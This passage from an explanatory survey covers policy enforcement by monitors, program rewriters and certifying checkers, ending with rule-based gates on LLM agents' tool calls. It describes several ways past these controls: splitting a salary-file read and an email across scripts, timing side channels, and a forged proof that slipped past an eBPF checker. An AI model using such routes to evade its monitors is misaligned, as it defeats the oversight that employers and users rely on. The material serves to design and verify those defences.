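Logicians rank undecidable problems in the *arithmetic hierarchy*, according to how many alternations of "there is" and "for every" their definitions need. Three levels matter here:

| Level | Form of the question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | There is a y that passes a decidable test | The program halts on some input |
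| Π1 | Every x passes a decidable test | The program never makes a forbidden transfer |
| Π2 | For every x there is a y such that the pair passes a decidable test | The program halts on every input |

Π2 contains everything in Σ1 and Π1. Static analysis enforces exactly the decidable policies, which lie below all three levels. The conditions EM1 to EM4 define exactly Π1. The policies that rewriters can enforce do not correspond to any level of the arithmetic hierarchy.

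The proof uses a universal program U, which can run any other program given to it as data. The policy requires a program to halt on exactly the same inputs as U. A rewriter can enforce this policy by discarding whatever program it receives and returning U. RW1 holds because U complies, and RW2 holds because every compliant program is by definition equivalent to U. But deciding whether a program complies is as hard as any problem in Π2. A level that contains this policy therefore contains all of Π2, including "halts on some input", which no rewriter can enforce.

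Hamlen and colleagues acknowledge that the U policy has no practical use, but it shows that how hard a policy is to decide does not reliably indicate how hard it is to enforce by rewriting.

### What monitors can really enforce

EM1 to EM4 include some policies that monitors can't really enforce, and RW1 and RW2 help to exclude them. Since a rewriter can insert a monitor into a program, any policy that a monitor really enforces should also be enforceable by rewriting. Hamlen and colleagues therefore define the monitor-enforceable policies as those that satisfy EM1 to EM4 and that a rewriter can also enforce.

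RW1 applies to the program together with its inserted monitor, so a policy can restrict the monitor too. In the earlier example of a service that lends out memory, the owner could also require that the monitor never suppress a program's use of the memory. EM1 to EM4 cannot express this requirement because they consider only the original program's traces.

The argument that this is the right class relies on *benevolent* detectors. A detector D is benevolent if there is an algorithm A that accepts or rejects finite traces such that, for every program M:

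> B1: if M violates the policy, A rejects every finite trace of M that fails D.
>
> B2: if M complies, A accepts every finite trace of M.

A monitor that uses A stops every trace that D would reject and never interferes with a compliant program. B1 allows the monitor to intervene early or reject harmless traces, as long as the program violates the policy on some input.

Of the two detectors for the memory policy, the one that reacts too late is benevolent, because an algorithm only has to scan the trace. The owner needs the one that rejects the announcement itself, but that detector is not benevolent, because no algorithm can make the prediction it requires.

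This problem does not arise for policies in the intersection. Hamlen and colleagues prove that, for these policies, every consistent detector that satisfies EM2 is benevolent, so the owner can choose the one that best describes the harm. The proof assumes an equivalence relation that suits in-lined monitors. An algorithm must be able to decide whether two finite traces are equivalent, and if they are, every beginning of one must be equivalent to some beginning of the other. The beginnings may differ in length, which allows for the extra steps that inserted checks take.

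Given a finite trace σ of M, the algorithm A alternates between two tasks. It runs R(M) on the inputs recorded in σ and compares σ with successively longer prefixes of the resulting trace. It also runs the search for violations of the policy by M. If A finds a match, it accepts, which is correct because R(M) complies with the policy and σ is equivalent to a prefix of one of its traces. If the search finds a violation, A rejects. A always halts, because RW2 guarantees a match if M complies, and the search finds a violation if M does not.

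### Where the five policies fall

The table lists the assistant's five policies with the examples from the theory. "Yes" means the mechanism can enforce the policy precisely for all programs, under the assumption in the last column.

| Policy | Static analysis | Monitor | Rewriter | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop within 100 steps | Yes | Yes | Yes | None beyond the model |
| Read-then-send rule | No | Yes | Yes | The mechanism sees confidential reads and can block email |
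| Transfer cap | No | Yes | Yes | It sees amounts, recipients and dates, and can block transfers |
| Personal-data rule | No | Yes | Yes | An algorithm recognises personal data without error |
| Secret-file rule | No | No | Yes | The rewriter controls every route to knowledge of the file |
| Confirmation rule | No | No | Yes | The assistant issues the confirmation itself, payments do not overlap, and nothing depends on a payment while the mechanism holds it back |
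| A ban on every available intervention | No | No | No | The rewriter has no interventions that the monitor lacks |
| Halt on some input | No | No | No | Equivalent programs halt on the same inputs |
| Accept no program | Yes | No | No | None beyond the model |

Several of these entries depend on the assumptions. For example, without an error-free test for personal data, none of the three mechanisms can enforce the personal-data rule as written, and the employer has to settle for a stricter one, such as a ban on attachments to unapproved addresses. Similarly, without the ban on interventions, a rewriter could easily enforce the rule that programs must never end by replacing every stop with an endless loop.

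For the confirmation rule, the rewriter uses the same buffering as an edit automaton. If the confirmation comes from the supplier instead, there is always a possible input on which it never arrives, so any program that pays violates the rule. The rewriter can then enforce the rule only by banning payments, which RW2 permits, although this defeats the assistant's purpose.

Hamlen claims that rewriting enforces strictly more policies than all other known approaches combined. The policy that accepts no program is a trivial exception. More seriously, the claim depends on a conjecture by Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider that rewriters can enforce every policy edit automata can. Ray refines the taxonomy for gates on AI agents and finds that letting a gate substitute one call for another does not enable it to enforce more policies. That theorem concerns properties of single traces, so it does not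 rule out a gate that hides the secret file.

The theory also assumes that rewriters have unlimited time and memory, so a policy that is enforceable in theory may be impractical to enforce. Hamlen and colleagues left open which policies rewriters can still enforce under realistic limits. Where static analysis works, it has practical advantages because it doesn't slow the program and it finds problems before the program runs, when there is nothing to undo.

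### Information flow

The secret-file rule is an example of *noninterference*, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on public outputs. A violation is a pair of traces with the same public inputs but different public outputs, so enforcement requires information about executions other than the current one. Researchers have tried analyzing the program's code to find which outputs depend on which inputs, and running extra copies of the program on other inputs.

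*Rewriting-Based Enforcement of Noninterference in Programs with Observable Intermediate Values* (Lamei and Fallah, 2016) takes the first approach. Its rewriter uses a *program dependence graph*, in which each node is a statement and each edge means that one statement may affect another, either by supplying a value or by controlling whether the other runs. A secret input can influence a public output only if a path leads from the input to the output, though a path doesn't prove that it does.

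This program, adapted from one of theirs, has such a path:

```
read a, b from a public source
read s from a secret source
if a = 0 then set b to s
output b publicly
```

The secret reaches the output only when a is 0. The rewriter works out this condition and changes the last line:

```
if a = 0 then output a default value, else output b
```

The test must not reveal the secret, so the rewriter uses only conditions on public variables and treats any condition on a secret variable as true. A default value is also unsafe when the secret controls whether the output happens. In "if s = 0, output a", an observer who sees any output would learn that s is 0, so the rewriter removes the statement.

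A program can also leak a secret through whether it produces output. Suppose a program loops forever if the secret s equals a, and otherwise outputs a. An observer who sees the output knows that s differs from a. The weaker of Lamei and Fallah's two policies, *progress-insensitive* noninterference, permits this leak by assuming that observers cannot tell a program that is stuck from one that is still computing. *Progress-sensitive* noninterference drops that assumption. To enforce it, the rewriter calls a loop analyser, which returns the condition under which a loop ends. Where a secret may affect a loop, the rewriter lets the loop run only if that condition holds. If the loop never ends and a secret controls whether it starts, the rewriter replaces the loop with a single pass through its body.

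*Transparent IFC Enforcement* (2020) shows that moving to a stricter notion of security strengthens soundness but can weaken transparency. Soundness is stronger because the mechanism must guarantee the stricter notion. Transparency is weaker if the mechanism promises to preserve only programs that meet that notion, because fewer programs do.

Lamei and Fallah weaken transparency to make their method work. They prove it only for programs with a perfect graph, in which every path is a real flow. In practice, graphs contain false paths. For example, a program may set b to 0 whether or not a secret equals b, and then output b. The output is always 0, but the graph may still contain a path to it from the secret, which causes the rewriter to delete a harmless output. The progress-sensitive version also excludes every program with a loop that the analyser cannot handle. Some programs are bound to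 have such a loop because termination is undecidable.

Their notion of *corrective enforcement* requires more than RW2 in another respect, because it also protects the good behaviour of bad programs. The rewriter must preserve any trace that is compatible with every other trace that has the same public inputs, even if the program leaks elsewhere. In the example above, all executions in which a is not 0 stay unchanged. This is closer to what an employer would want for the assistant, but the method would not help much with the language model. Once the model has read a secret, a dependence graph would presumably show a path from the secret to every later reply, and the rewriter would blank them all.

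### Running several copies

*Runtime Enforcement of Security Policies on Black Box Reactive Programs* (Ngo, Massacci and colleagues, 2015) studies a mechanism that has no access to a program's code or internal state. The mechanism can intercept the program's inputs and outputs and run extra copies of the program on other inputs. It must answer each input before the next one arrives, so it cannot buffer events as edit automata do.

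One extra copy of the program is enough to enforce noninterference. The original receives all inputs, and the copy receives only the public ones. If both produce the same public output, the mechanism releases it. If their outputs differ after a public input, the mechanism releases the copy's output, which cannot depend on secrets because the copy never receives them. If a secret input triggers a public output, the mechanism replaces that output with one that only people cleared for secrets can see.

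This is close to the comparison of two copies that Hamlen and colleagues ruled out for monitors. It works here because Ngo and colleagues consider only deterministic programs that answer every input in finite time, so the mechanism never waits forever for one of the copies. They acknowledge that some of their results fail for programs that can get stuck on an input.

Corrections can also undermine each other. Ngo and colleagues give the example of a policy that inputs 0 and 1 must produce opposite outputs, also 0 or 1, and a program that always outputs 0. On input 0, a naive mechanism changes the output to 1 because input 1 would also produce 0. On input 1, it changes the output to 1 for the same reason, so the corrected program always outputs 1 and still violates the policy. The solution is to order the inputs. The mechanism leaves the output for 0 alone and compares the output for 1 with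 its own final output for 0. The corrected program then outputs 0 for 0 and 1 for 1, which complies.

The general version of this construction covers *hypersafety* policies, for which any violation shows up in some finite set of finite observations of the program. Ngo and colleagues prove that their mechanism can enforce any such policy if at least one program satisfies it and an algorithm can decide which sets of observations rule out compliance. They also show that no policy outside hypersafety can be enforced in this way. They could not close the gap between these sufficient and necessary conditions.

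The drawback is computing time. Enforcing noninterference takes roughly one copy of the program for each level of secrecy, but the general construction checks each input sequence against all earlier ones in the ordering, which is too slow to be practical. For some policies, there may be no known faster method. Ngo and colleagues found none for the policy that a program's runs must never together reveal all the shares of a divided secret.

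A rewriter can enforce every policy that this mechanism can. Ngo and colleagues looked for a policy that only a rewriter can enforce and found none, at least for programs that always answer, but they have not proved that none exists. If none exists, access to the code adds little enforcement power, which would be good news for systems such as language models, whose internals are hard to analyse. However, if an assistant samples its replies at random, both copies would need to make the same random choices. The mechanism would also have to intercept the extra copy's actions, because otherwise the assistant might, for example, pay an invoice twice.

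In some settings, it is not possible to run several copies of a system side by side. Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues distinguish a parallel model, in which an enforcer corrects the outputs of several executions at once, from a sequential model, in which a single system produces one trace after another. In the sequential model, the outputs of earlier traces have already been released when a conflict appears, so the enforcer can correct only the current trace.

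## Checking the rewritten program instead of trusting the rewriter

Soundness (RW1) has to hold for every program a rewriter could receive, so proving it for a real tool means verifying the whole tool, which can be very large. *Aspect-Oriented Runtime Monitor Certification* (Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar, 2012) reports that one Java rewriter has over 900,000 lines of code, including the AspectJ system it builds on. A proof would also soon be out of date for rewriters used in areas such as web advertising, because developers revise them whenever new attacks appear.

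The alternative, as with the Flash advertisements described earlier, is to leave the rewriter unverified and have a small trusted checker examine each rewritten program. The checker uses the same policy as the rewriter and rejects any program it cannot verify as compliant. A bug in the rewriter then causes rejected programs instead of policy violations. Whoever wrote the suspicious program can even run the rewriter on their own computer, since nobody relies on it. Checking these programs is also easier than verifying arbitrary software, because the rewriter has already filled them with guards in a familiar style.

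This division of labour fails if the policy contains the guards' code, as it does in many rewriting tools. A checker can then confirm that the code is in place, but not that it prevents violations, so everyone still has to trust whoever wrote it. Sridhar and Hamlen point out in *Flexible In-lined Reference Monitor Certification* that such a checker also has to repeat much of the rewriter's work to compare the results. They prefer policies that only describe the permitted sequences of events, as Schneider's security automata do, and leave the choice of guards to the rewriter.

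### Following every path to an email

Suppose the office assistant downloads a script that emails a weekly summary and includes pay figures if the user asks for them. To enforce the read-then-send rule, a rewriter adds a variable s:

```
1  set s to 0
2  if the user did not ask for pay figures, go to line 5
3  set s to 1
4  read the salary file
5  if s = 1, halt
6  email the summary
```

Lines 2, 4 and 6 come from the original script, and the rewriter added the other three.

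The checker follows both branches of every test, without running the script, and works out what must be true at each line. It tracks the variable s and the state of the policy's automaton, A, which is 0 for "no file read" and 1 for "file read". A does not appear in the script. The checker updates it when it reaches an event that matters to the policy.

| After line | If the user did not ask | If the user asked |
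|---|---|---|
| 1 | A = 0, s = 0 | A = 0, s = 0 |
| 3 | Skipped | A = 0, s = 1 |
| 4 | Skipped | A = 1, s = 1 |
| 5 | A = 0, s = 0 | The script has halted |
| 6 | The email is permitted because A = 0 | Never reached |

A is 0 on every path that reaches the email, so the checker accepts the script. Computer scientists call this technique *abstract interpretation* because the checker works with facts about the variables instead of their actual values.

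Hamlen, Jones and Sridhar's checker for Java, Cheko, works this way. It requires s and A to agree almost everywhere, but allows them to differ in short stretches of inserted code, as they do between lines 3 and 4. The rewriter supplies hints about where these stretches are and which variables hold the monitor's state, which Cheko uses to save time. A wrong hint can slow Cheko down or make it reject a good program, but cannot make it accept a bad one.

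Suppose a faulty rewriter leaves out line 5. The path on which the user asked for pay figures then reaches the email with A = 1. The automaton has no transition for an email in that state, so the checker rejects the script.

Cheko exposed a flaw in the rewriter SPoX that its developers, Hamlen and colleagues, had not known about. They tested Cheko on 24 Java applications that SPoX had processed, and Cheko at first rejected six. The original code of all six contained general exception handlers, which take over when an operation fails. A failure inside a guard could make the program jump to such a handler before the guard had finished, so the monitor's variable no longer matched the true state. The researchers edited the six programs by hand so that the handlers no longer covered the guards, and Cheko then accepted them.

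A checker also rejects some harmless programs. Suppose the script has no guards and reads the salary file only if n² + n is odd, where n is a whole number the user types in. The script never reads the file, because n² + n is always even. A checker that cannot prove this follows both branches, finds a path from the read to the email and rejects the script. If the rewriter adds lines 1, 3 and 5, the checker accepts the script, and the guard never halts it.

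Adding guards doesn't help when the checker cannot interpret them. For example, a monitor might keep each object's state in a hash table, which computes where to store an item from the item itself. Cheko cannot verify such a monitor, even a correct one, because its constraint language cannot express when two items would be stored in the same place.

### Why a sound checker must be incomplete

Write P for the set of programs that comply with a policy and V for the set that the checker accepts. In Sridhar and Hamlen's definitions:

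The checker is sound if every program in V is in P, and complete if every program in P is in V.

A checker that is both sound and complete accepts exactly the programs that comply with the policy. Since the checker always finishes with an answer, the policy would then be decidable. A sound checker for an undecidable policy must therefore reject some compliant programs. It must reject infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, we could add them to the checker as a list of exceptions and it would decide the policy.

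The read-then-send rule is undecidable for the same reason as a ban on forbidden transfers. Sridhar and Hamlen say that no non-trivial policy can have a sound and complete checker, which is slightly too strong, because a decidable policy such as "stop within 100 steps" can have one.

What matters in practice is whether a rewriter can turn every compliant program into one that the checker accepts. If it can, Sridhar and Hamlen call the policy *P-verifiable*. (The P in this name is their letter for the set V.) V must be decidable and contained in P, and there must be a rewriter R that always finishes, such that:

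> for every M in P, R(M) ≈ M and R(M) is in V.

The read-then-send rule meets this definition if V contains the programs that pass the check described above. Suppose R adds the variable s, sets it to 1 before each confidential read, and inserts a guard before each email. If M complies, it never sends an email after a confidential read, so the guards never halt it and R(M) behaves like M apart from small delays. R(M) is also in V, because no path can get past a guard when s = 1.

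The checker's incompleteness therefore leads to some extra tests at run time, but users can still run all their compliant programs. The definition allows R to do anything with programs that break the rule. If R returns such a program unguarded, the checker rejects it. Practical rewriters also insert guards into these programs, so that users can run them up to the first violation.

How much the added guards slow the program also depends on what the checker can prove on its own. If it can prove that no confidential read comes before an email, the rewriter can leave out the guard and the program runs faster. But such a checker is likely to be larger, which means more code to trust.

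### Types, model checking and proofs

Researchers have built checkers of this kind for *bytecode*, the compact instructions in which developers distribute Java, .NET and Flash programs. The virtual machine that runs bytecode enforces type safety, which stops a program from writing to arbitrary memory or jumping to arbitrary instructions. Without these restrictions, a program could escape the guard by overwriting s or jumping from line 4 straight to line 6.

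*Certified In-lined Reference Monitoring on .NET* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2005) presented Mobile, a system that uses types to check the rewritten program. A type usually records what kind of value a variable holds, such as a number or a piece of text. In Mobile, it can also record which events have happened to an object. The policy gives each class of object a set of permitted event sequences. For files, these could be any number of rounds of opening the file, reading it one to three times and closing it. If a file's type records "open, read", the checker accepts another read because "open, read, read" begins a permitted sequence. It would reject a fourth read in the same round.

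The types cannot track an object once the program stores it where other parts of the program can reach it. Mobile therefore requires the program to *pack* such an object first, together with an integer that records its state. When the program later *unpacks* the object, the checker has no information about its history, so the program has to test the integer. In the branch where the test succeeds, the checker can assume the corresponding history. A simple rewriter can insert code to unpack, test and repack the object around every event, while a more sophisticated one omits tests whose results the types already imply.

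The guarantee depends on whether the program ends normally. If it does, every object has gone through a complete permitted sequence, so the program has closed every file it opened. If it runs forever or gets stuck, each object has gone through only the beginning of a permitted sequence. The type checker has about 1,000 lines of code, and the trusted library for packing and unpacking has about ten. Mobile cannot express policies that relate several objects, such as a rule that every file opened for writing must be connected to an encryption object.

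Sridhar and Hamlen describe a checker for ActionScript, the language of Flash, that uses *model checking*. It follows paths through the code and tests each reachable state against the policy. Any number of rewriters can share this checker, and it returns a counterexample when it rejects a program. Cheko extends the approach to Java and to policies that depend on details of a call, such as the name of a file. It has 14,300 lines of code, far more than Mobile's checker but a small fraction of the 900,000-line rewriter.

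One policy in the Cheko tests is close to the read-then-send rule, since it forbids network sends after the program has accessed the Windows directory. Hamlen and colleagues enforced it on a weather widget and a YouTube downloader, neither of which violated it. For the widget, rewriting took 12 seconds and increased the program from 288 to 294 kilobytes, and checking the result took about five minutes. The slowest check, of a program called Webgoat, took three hours, only two minutes of which was model checking. The researchers attribute much of the overhead in their tests to engineering details, such as slow switching between the checker's separate modules.

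In *proof-carrying code*, the supplier sends the program with a proof that it complies. The recipient only has to check the proof, which is usually much easier than finding one. *A Proof Carrying Code Framework for Inlined Reference Monitors in Java Bytecode* (Dam and Lundblad, 2018) applied this idea to Java applications for mobile phones.

Their proofs compare the monitor in the program with a *ghost monitor*, a set of annotations that track what the monitor's state should be. The phone adds these annotations itself, so the supplier cannot tamper with them, and it never executes them. The proof attaches a statement to every instruction, and together these statements show that the real and ghost monitors are in the same state whenever the program calls or returns from a method. A forbidden call would put the ghost monitor in an error state that the real monitor does not have, so proving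 that their states match also proves that the program makes no forbidden calls.

Most of the checking is simple. Outside the inserted code, the phone only needs to confirm that no instruction writes to the monitor's variable. Only the guards need detailed checking. Dam and Lundblad tried the method on a game of Snake, with a policy that forbids the game from sending data over the network after reading the phone's memory. The proof added 2.6 kilobytes to a 43.7-kilobyte program. A computer generated the proof in 0.8 seconds, and a Sony-Ericsson phone checked it in about 0.12 seconds.

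| System | Policy language | What the checker examines | What stays trusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile | Permitted event sequences for each object | Types that record each object's history | Type checker, small packing library, .NET virtual machine |
| ActionScript checker and Cheko | Security automata without guard code | Every path through the rewritten program | Path-following checker, virtual machine |
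| Java proof-carrying code | Conditions on calls and returns | The supplier's proof, against a ghost monitor | Proof checker, ghost monitor, virtual machine |

Dam and Lundblad acknowledge that their approach does not provide complete mediation. They treat each call to the phone's built-in functions as a single step with an unknown result, so the monitor does not observe what happens inside the call. If a built-in function for displaying a page also contacted a server, a policy that mentioned only the function for opening connections would miss that contact.

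### Code that appears at run time

In 2011, Sridhar and Hamlen identified three unsolved problems for these checkers: run-time code generation, concurrency and proof of transparency. Later work has dealt with only parts of them.

Languages such as JavaScript have a function called `eval`, which runs a piece of text as a program. A checker that examines the code in advance can inspect the call to `eval` but not the text, some of which may come from a user. The recipient may also be unable to send this new code through the rewriter. In web advertising, for example, the publisher or distributor typically rewrites the advertisement and the recipient only checks it. Earlier work on in-lined monitors mostly rejected code created at run time or assumed that it was harmless, but studies of real web pages found that such code was widespread and a major source of attacks.

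Some analyses can work out which texts a program might build. Sridhar and Hamlen doubt that these are enough, because many of them ignore a program's conditions and assume that either branch may run. If the rewriter inserted a correct guard, such as "if the text is not on the approved list, halt", such an analysis would still treat every text as possible. Sridhar and Hamlen suggest an analysis that takes conditions into account. It would only have to handle enough kinds of test to give rewriters a useful range of guards.

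Neither Java system solves this problem. Cheko handles most uses of *reflection*, which lets a program look up its own methods and variables by name at run time, but rejects programs that could use reflection to change variables in the class that holds the monitor's state. Dam and Lundblad exclude reflection because their method depends on recognising calls in the code.

An assistant that writes and runs its own scripts also generates code at run time. The employer can handle this more easily than the recipient of an advertisement can, because it can keep the rewriter available and process each new script before it runs. The variable s would have to keep its value between scripts. Otherwise, the assistant could read the salary file in one script and email it in another.

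### Programs that do several things at once

A guard that works in a sequential program can fail in one with several *threads*, which run at the same time and share memory. Suppose a supplier has received 600 today, and two threads each propose to send another 300. Both guards read the total of 600, calculate that 900 is within the cap, and allow the transfer, so the supplier ends up with 1,200.

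The rewriter can prevent this with a lock, which allows only one thread at a time to test the total, make the transfer and update the total. But while one thread makes a slow transfer, every other thread has to wait. Real systems use more complicated schemes, and Sridhar and Hamlen knew of no checker that could verify such schemes in general without trusting them.

Concurrency also makes policies ambiguous. The read-then-send rule forbids an email "after" a confidential read, but a script could start reading the salary file, start sending an email, and receive the file's contents while the email is still being sent. The policy has to specify which overlaps are acceptable.

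Mobile supports concurrent programs through its trusted library. Packing and unpacking use locks, and unpacking leaves the package empty, so only one thread at a time can hold an object. This approach depends on trusting one particular locking scheme. Cheko handles only sequential programs, but Dam and Lundblad outline an extension in which the statements in a proof may depend only on variables whose locks the current thread holds, since no other thread can change those variables while it holds the locks.

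### Proving that compliant programs keep their behaviour

The checkers described so far verify soundness but rely on the rewriter for transparency, so a rewriter that replaced every program with "halt" would pass under the read-then-send rule. This priority makes sense for the recipient, because a violation is usually worse than a malfunction, but a critical system that stops working for no good reason also fails its users.

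Checking transparency requires comparing the rewritten program with the original, and program equivalence is undecidable. A transparency checker would have to accept changes that affect only violations and reject all others. Chudnov and Naumann proved by hand that a particular rewriter for information-flow policies was transparent. Sridhar and Hamlen describe this as the first such proof for a real in-lined monitor, but it covers only that rewriting algorithm.

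Si and Zhang (2026), in *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, built a checker that tests whether two programs are equivalent and uses no security policy. Their system, CertiBlock, removes redundant code from programs in Scratch, a language in which children and hobbyists assemble programs from blocks. An untrusted optimiser proposes each deletion, and the trusted checker checks whether the program still behaves the same.

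CertiBlock states its equivalence relation as an *observation lens*. The lens for players includes the frames on the screen, sounds, questions to the player, visible variables and whether the program ends. Deleting a comment changes nothing a player can observe, but someone editing the program can see the difference.

Suppose a character moves to the centre of the screen and then to the left before the screen is redrawn. The player never sees it in the centre, so the optimiser can delete the first move. This would be wrong if the character were drawing a line as it moved, or if the program copied the character between the two moves. The checker tests for these and similar cases, and rejects the deletion if it cannot rule them out. It can do this because it handles only six kinds of edit and requires the rest of the program to be unchanged.

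In a sample of 300 public projects, the checker accepted at least one change in 283 and took less than a tenth of a second per project on average. Most of these changes were simple tidying, such as removing comments and unused images.

An audit of an earlier version of the checker found eight kinds of error that it accepted, even though it had passed the tests for each kind of edit. In one case, deleting an unused costume renumbered the costumes after it, which changed a number that another character displayed on the screen. After fixing these errors, Si and Zhang generated 4,278 faulty edits, each by adding an undeclared change to a proposed edit, and the checker rejected them all. This is good evidence that the checker catches undeclared changes, but weaker evidence that it tests for every way a declared change could become visible. To look for visible effects it had missed, they ran accepted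 programs before and after the change on the real Scratch virtual machine. They found no differences in behaviour, although they could not compare six programs whose behaviour varied from run to run.

CertiBlock does not yet solve the problem for monitors, because a monitor is supposed to change a program's behaviour when a violation is about to occur. Its trusted checker is also larger than the optimiser it checks, at 9,921 lines compared with 3,060. The checker still lets developers extend the optimiser without adding to the code that users must trust, as long as the new version proposes the same kinds of edit.

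### Isolating native code

Native machine code runs directly on the processor, without a virtual machine to protect the guards. *Software fault isolation* provides this protection by inserting guards that restrict the program's memory accesses and jumps.

Native Client, Google's system for running untrusted native code, uses this approach for x86 processors. Dam and Lundblad explain that a modified compiler produces programs that use only part of the x86 instruction set. These programs are simple enough for the recipient to analyse directly, without a proof from the supplier. Dam and Lundblad expect less runtime overhead than with a monitor that tracks a program's history, but the approach supports a narrower range of programs and policies.

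Sridhar and Hamlen describe the safety argument for Native Client and a related system, PittSFIeld, as extremely rigorous, because it rests on a machine-checked proof that the guards are adequate. The proof covers only a specific policy on memory and control flow. That policy does not depend on earlier events, so the monitor keeps no running total or history that threads could corrupt. For the same reason, isolation alone cannot enforce the read-then-send rule, but it can protect the variable s and the guard in a native program that enforces the rule.

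### When the checker itself is wrong

A small checker reduces the amount of trusted code, but an error in it can undo the whole guarantee. Linux, for example, lets users extend its kernel with small programs in a bytecode called eBPF. Before loading a program, the kernel analyses it and rejects it unless the analysis shows that it uses memory safely and always ends.

The analysis rejects some safe programs because it tracks the range of each value separately. Suppose a program writes n bytes into an 800-byte area and then writes up to 800 − n bytes directly after them. It never writes past the end. But the analysis records only that n and 800 − n each lie between 0 and 800, so it calculates that the second write could reach byte 1,600.

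The eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF) uses proof-carrying code to accept more of these programs. When the analysis fails, the kernel generates a formula that is true only if the program can reach this point and access memory out of bounds. An untrusted solver outside the kernel then tries to prove that the formula can never be true. If it finds a proof and a checker inside the kernel verifies it, the kernel continues analyzing the program. As with a checked rewriter, an untrusted component produces something that a trusted one checks, although BCF does not rewrite the program.

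*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) found 13 bugs in this checker, which has about 5,000 lines of code. The checker accepted some kinds of proof step without checking their conclusions. These made up 7.2% of all proof steps in the programs that BCF's developers used for their own evaluation.

Another bug was in a rule for comparing products, under which y × a is less than x × a exactly when a is positive and y is less than x, or a is negative and y is greater than x. This is true for ordinary whole numbers, but computers store numbers in a fixed number of bits, and a product that is too large can wrap around to a negative number. With 8 bits, 64 × 2 gives −128 instead of 128. If y is 64, x is 0 and a is 2, then y × a is less than x × a, but the rule gives the opposite result.

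Anything can be proved from a single false statement, and Cai and colleagues used this one to construct a 13-step proof that the checker accepted as a refutation of any formula, including one that is always true. They also confirmed that a kernel with this checker accepted forged proofs, which an attacker could have used to get an unsafe program past the safety check.

Keel is their replacement for the checker. They specified it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can also check mathematical proofs, and then wrote a C implementation of about 6,600 lines. The Lean proofs establish the following:

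- If the specification accepts a proof, the formula can never be true.
- The C code accepts a proof only if the specification does.
- The C code makes no memory errors and releases all the memory it uses.
- Its running time and memory use grow at most in proportion to the size of its input, so nobody can stall the kernel with a small but malicious proof.

The second and fourth results alone required about 65,000 lines of proof, roughly ten for each line of C code. Cai and colleagues made further extensions easy by storing 164 algebraic rules as data, so a developer who adds a rule has to prove only that the rule is correct. They discovered the error with products when the proof for that rule failed.

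The proofs did not make Keel slower. Inside the kernel, it checked proofs 1.3 times as fast overall as the old checker, mainly because it stored formulas better. The kernel made the same decision with either checker on each of the 1,588 program files from the BCF project, while Keel rejected the forged proofs.

### What the proofs assume about the machine

Even with a correct checker, each guarantee rests on a model of the system that runs the program, and the systems differ in how closely their proofs match the code in use:

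| System | What the soundness proof covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile | A model of the .NET language with one thread | Several threads and some clean-up code, which the implementation supports |
| Cheko | A core subset of Java bytecode | The checker's own Prolog and Java code |
| Java proof-carrying code | The method, in a proof that a computer has checked | Calls by reflection and events inside built-in functions |
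| CertiBlock | An abstract model of Scratch and of part of the checker | The Python checker that actually runs |
| Keel | The C code of the checker | The analysis that writes the formula, the C compiler and the kernel functions that Keel calls |

Keel's proof comes closest to the running code, but it still leaves out steps that affect safety. If the kernel's analysis produces the wrong formula, Keel may correctly verify a proof that is irrelevant to the program's safety.

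All five proofs also describe only what a virtual machine or a C program should do, and assume that the hardware carries it out faithfully. A processor fault that changed s from 1 to 0 would let the assistant's script send the email, even though the checker had correctly accepted the script.

*Side channels* are effects of a computation, such as its running time, that reveal information without any explicit output, even when the processor works as designed. A script could read the salary file and then run for one millisecond for every thousand in the director's salary, while another program on the same computer measured the time. The script would send no email, so a checker for the read-then-send rule would accept it. Keel's limit on running time does not address this leak, because it counts abstract steps and sets only a maximum. To rule out the leak, the employer would need a policy that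 treats running time as an event, and a model of the processor accurate enough to predict it.

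## Rule-based gates on the actions of AI agents

If a program sends email, a rewriter can put a guard in front of the instruction that sends it. A language model has no such instruction to guard, because it is a large array of numbers from which a computer calculates the next piece of text. The same numbers are used to summarise a calendar and to request a payment, and nobody knows how to edit them so that the model provably never requests a forbidden payment.

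However, the model's text has no effect by itself. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent as a loop. The model produces text, a runtime looks for a tool call in it, a tool runner executes the call, and the runtime adds the result to the model's next prompt. Everything between the model and the tools is ordinary software, so developers can put a gate there without knowing how the model works.

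### One call through the gate

*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested gates on a customer service agent for a simulated airline. The tasks come from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and changes a database. For example, a customer might ask to cancel a ticket that the airline's policy forbids cancelling.

1. The model proposes a call to the cancellation tool with the reservation number, and the gate intercepts the call.
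2. The gate reads the current state from the database, including the fare, the insurance and whether the customer has already flown part of the trip. Some rules also need the history of the session. For example, one gate blocks changes to any record that the agent has not read.
3. The gate evaluates its rule, which is a short piece of code that makes no changes and does not consult a model.
4. The rule rejects the cancellation. With several gates, the first rejection decides.
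5. The tool does not run, so the reservation stays as it was. In place of a result, the model receives the reason for the rejection and can try something else.

Without the gate, the airline's tool would have cancelled the reservation and reported success, because it checks that the reservation exists but not whether the policy permits the cancellation. Reddy and colleagues found that 78% of the failures of an agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, were silent in this way, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

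Their gates *fail open*, which means that if a gate's own code crashes, the call goes ahead. This keeps a crash from stopping legitimate work, but the guarantee holds only while the gate doesn't crash. For the transfer cap, an employer would probably prefer that the transfer be blocked if the gate crashes.

### What a gate can enforce with exact answers

Ray's preprint contains a theorem about which policies such gates can enforce. The gate follows a state machine with a finite number of control states, a few registers for data such as a user's name, and counters, which can include one for each recipient of money. It can also use the answers to a fixed set of yes-or-no questions, such as whether an email contains personal data, and the theorem assumes that every answer is correct. A *good prefix* of a policy is a finite trace that contains no irreparable violation.

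> A gate can enforce a nonempty policy P soundly and transparently if and only if P is a safety property and a state machine of this kind recognises the good prefixes of P.

For one direction, suppose the state machine exists. The gate runs it alongside the agent and blocks exactly those calls that would produce a bad prefix. The effects then never violate P, and an agent whose calls comply with P is never blocked.

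For the other direction, suppose that a gate enforces P but P is not a safety property. Then some infinite trace x violates P even though each of its finite beginnings has a compliant continuation. Let the agent propose the events of x one by one. At each step, the events so far, including the proposed one, have a compliant continuation, so a transparent gate must allow the proposed event. The gate therefore allows all of x, which makes it unsound. Letting the gate choose randomly doesn't avoid this, because a gate that is transparent with probability one must also allow x with probability one.

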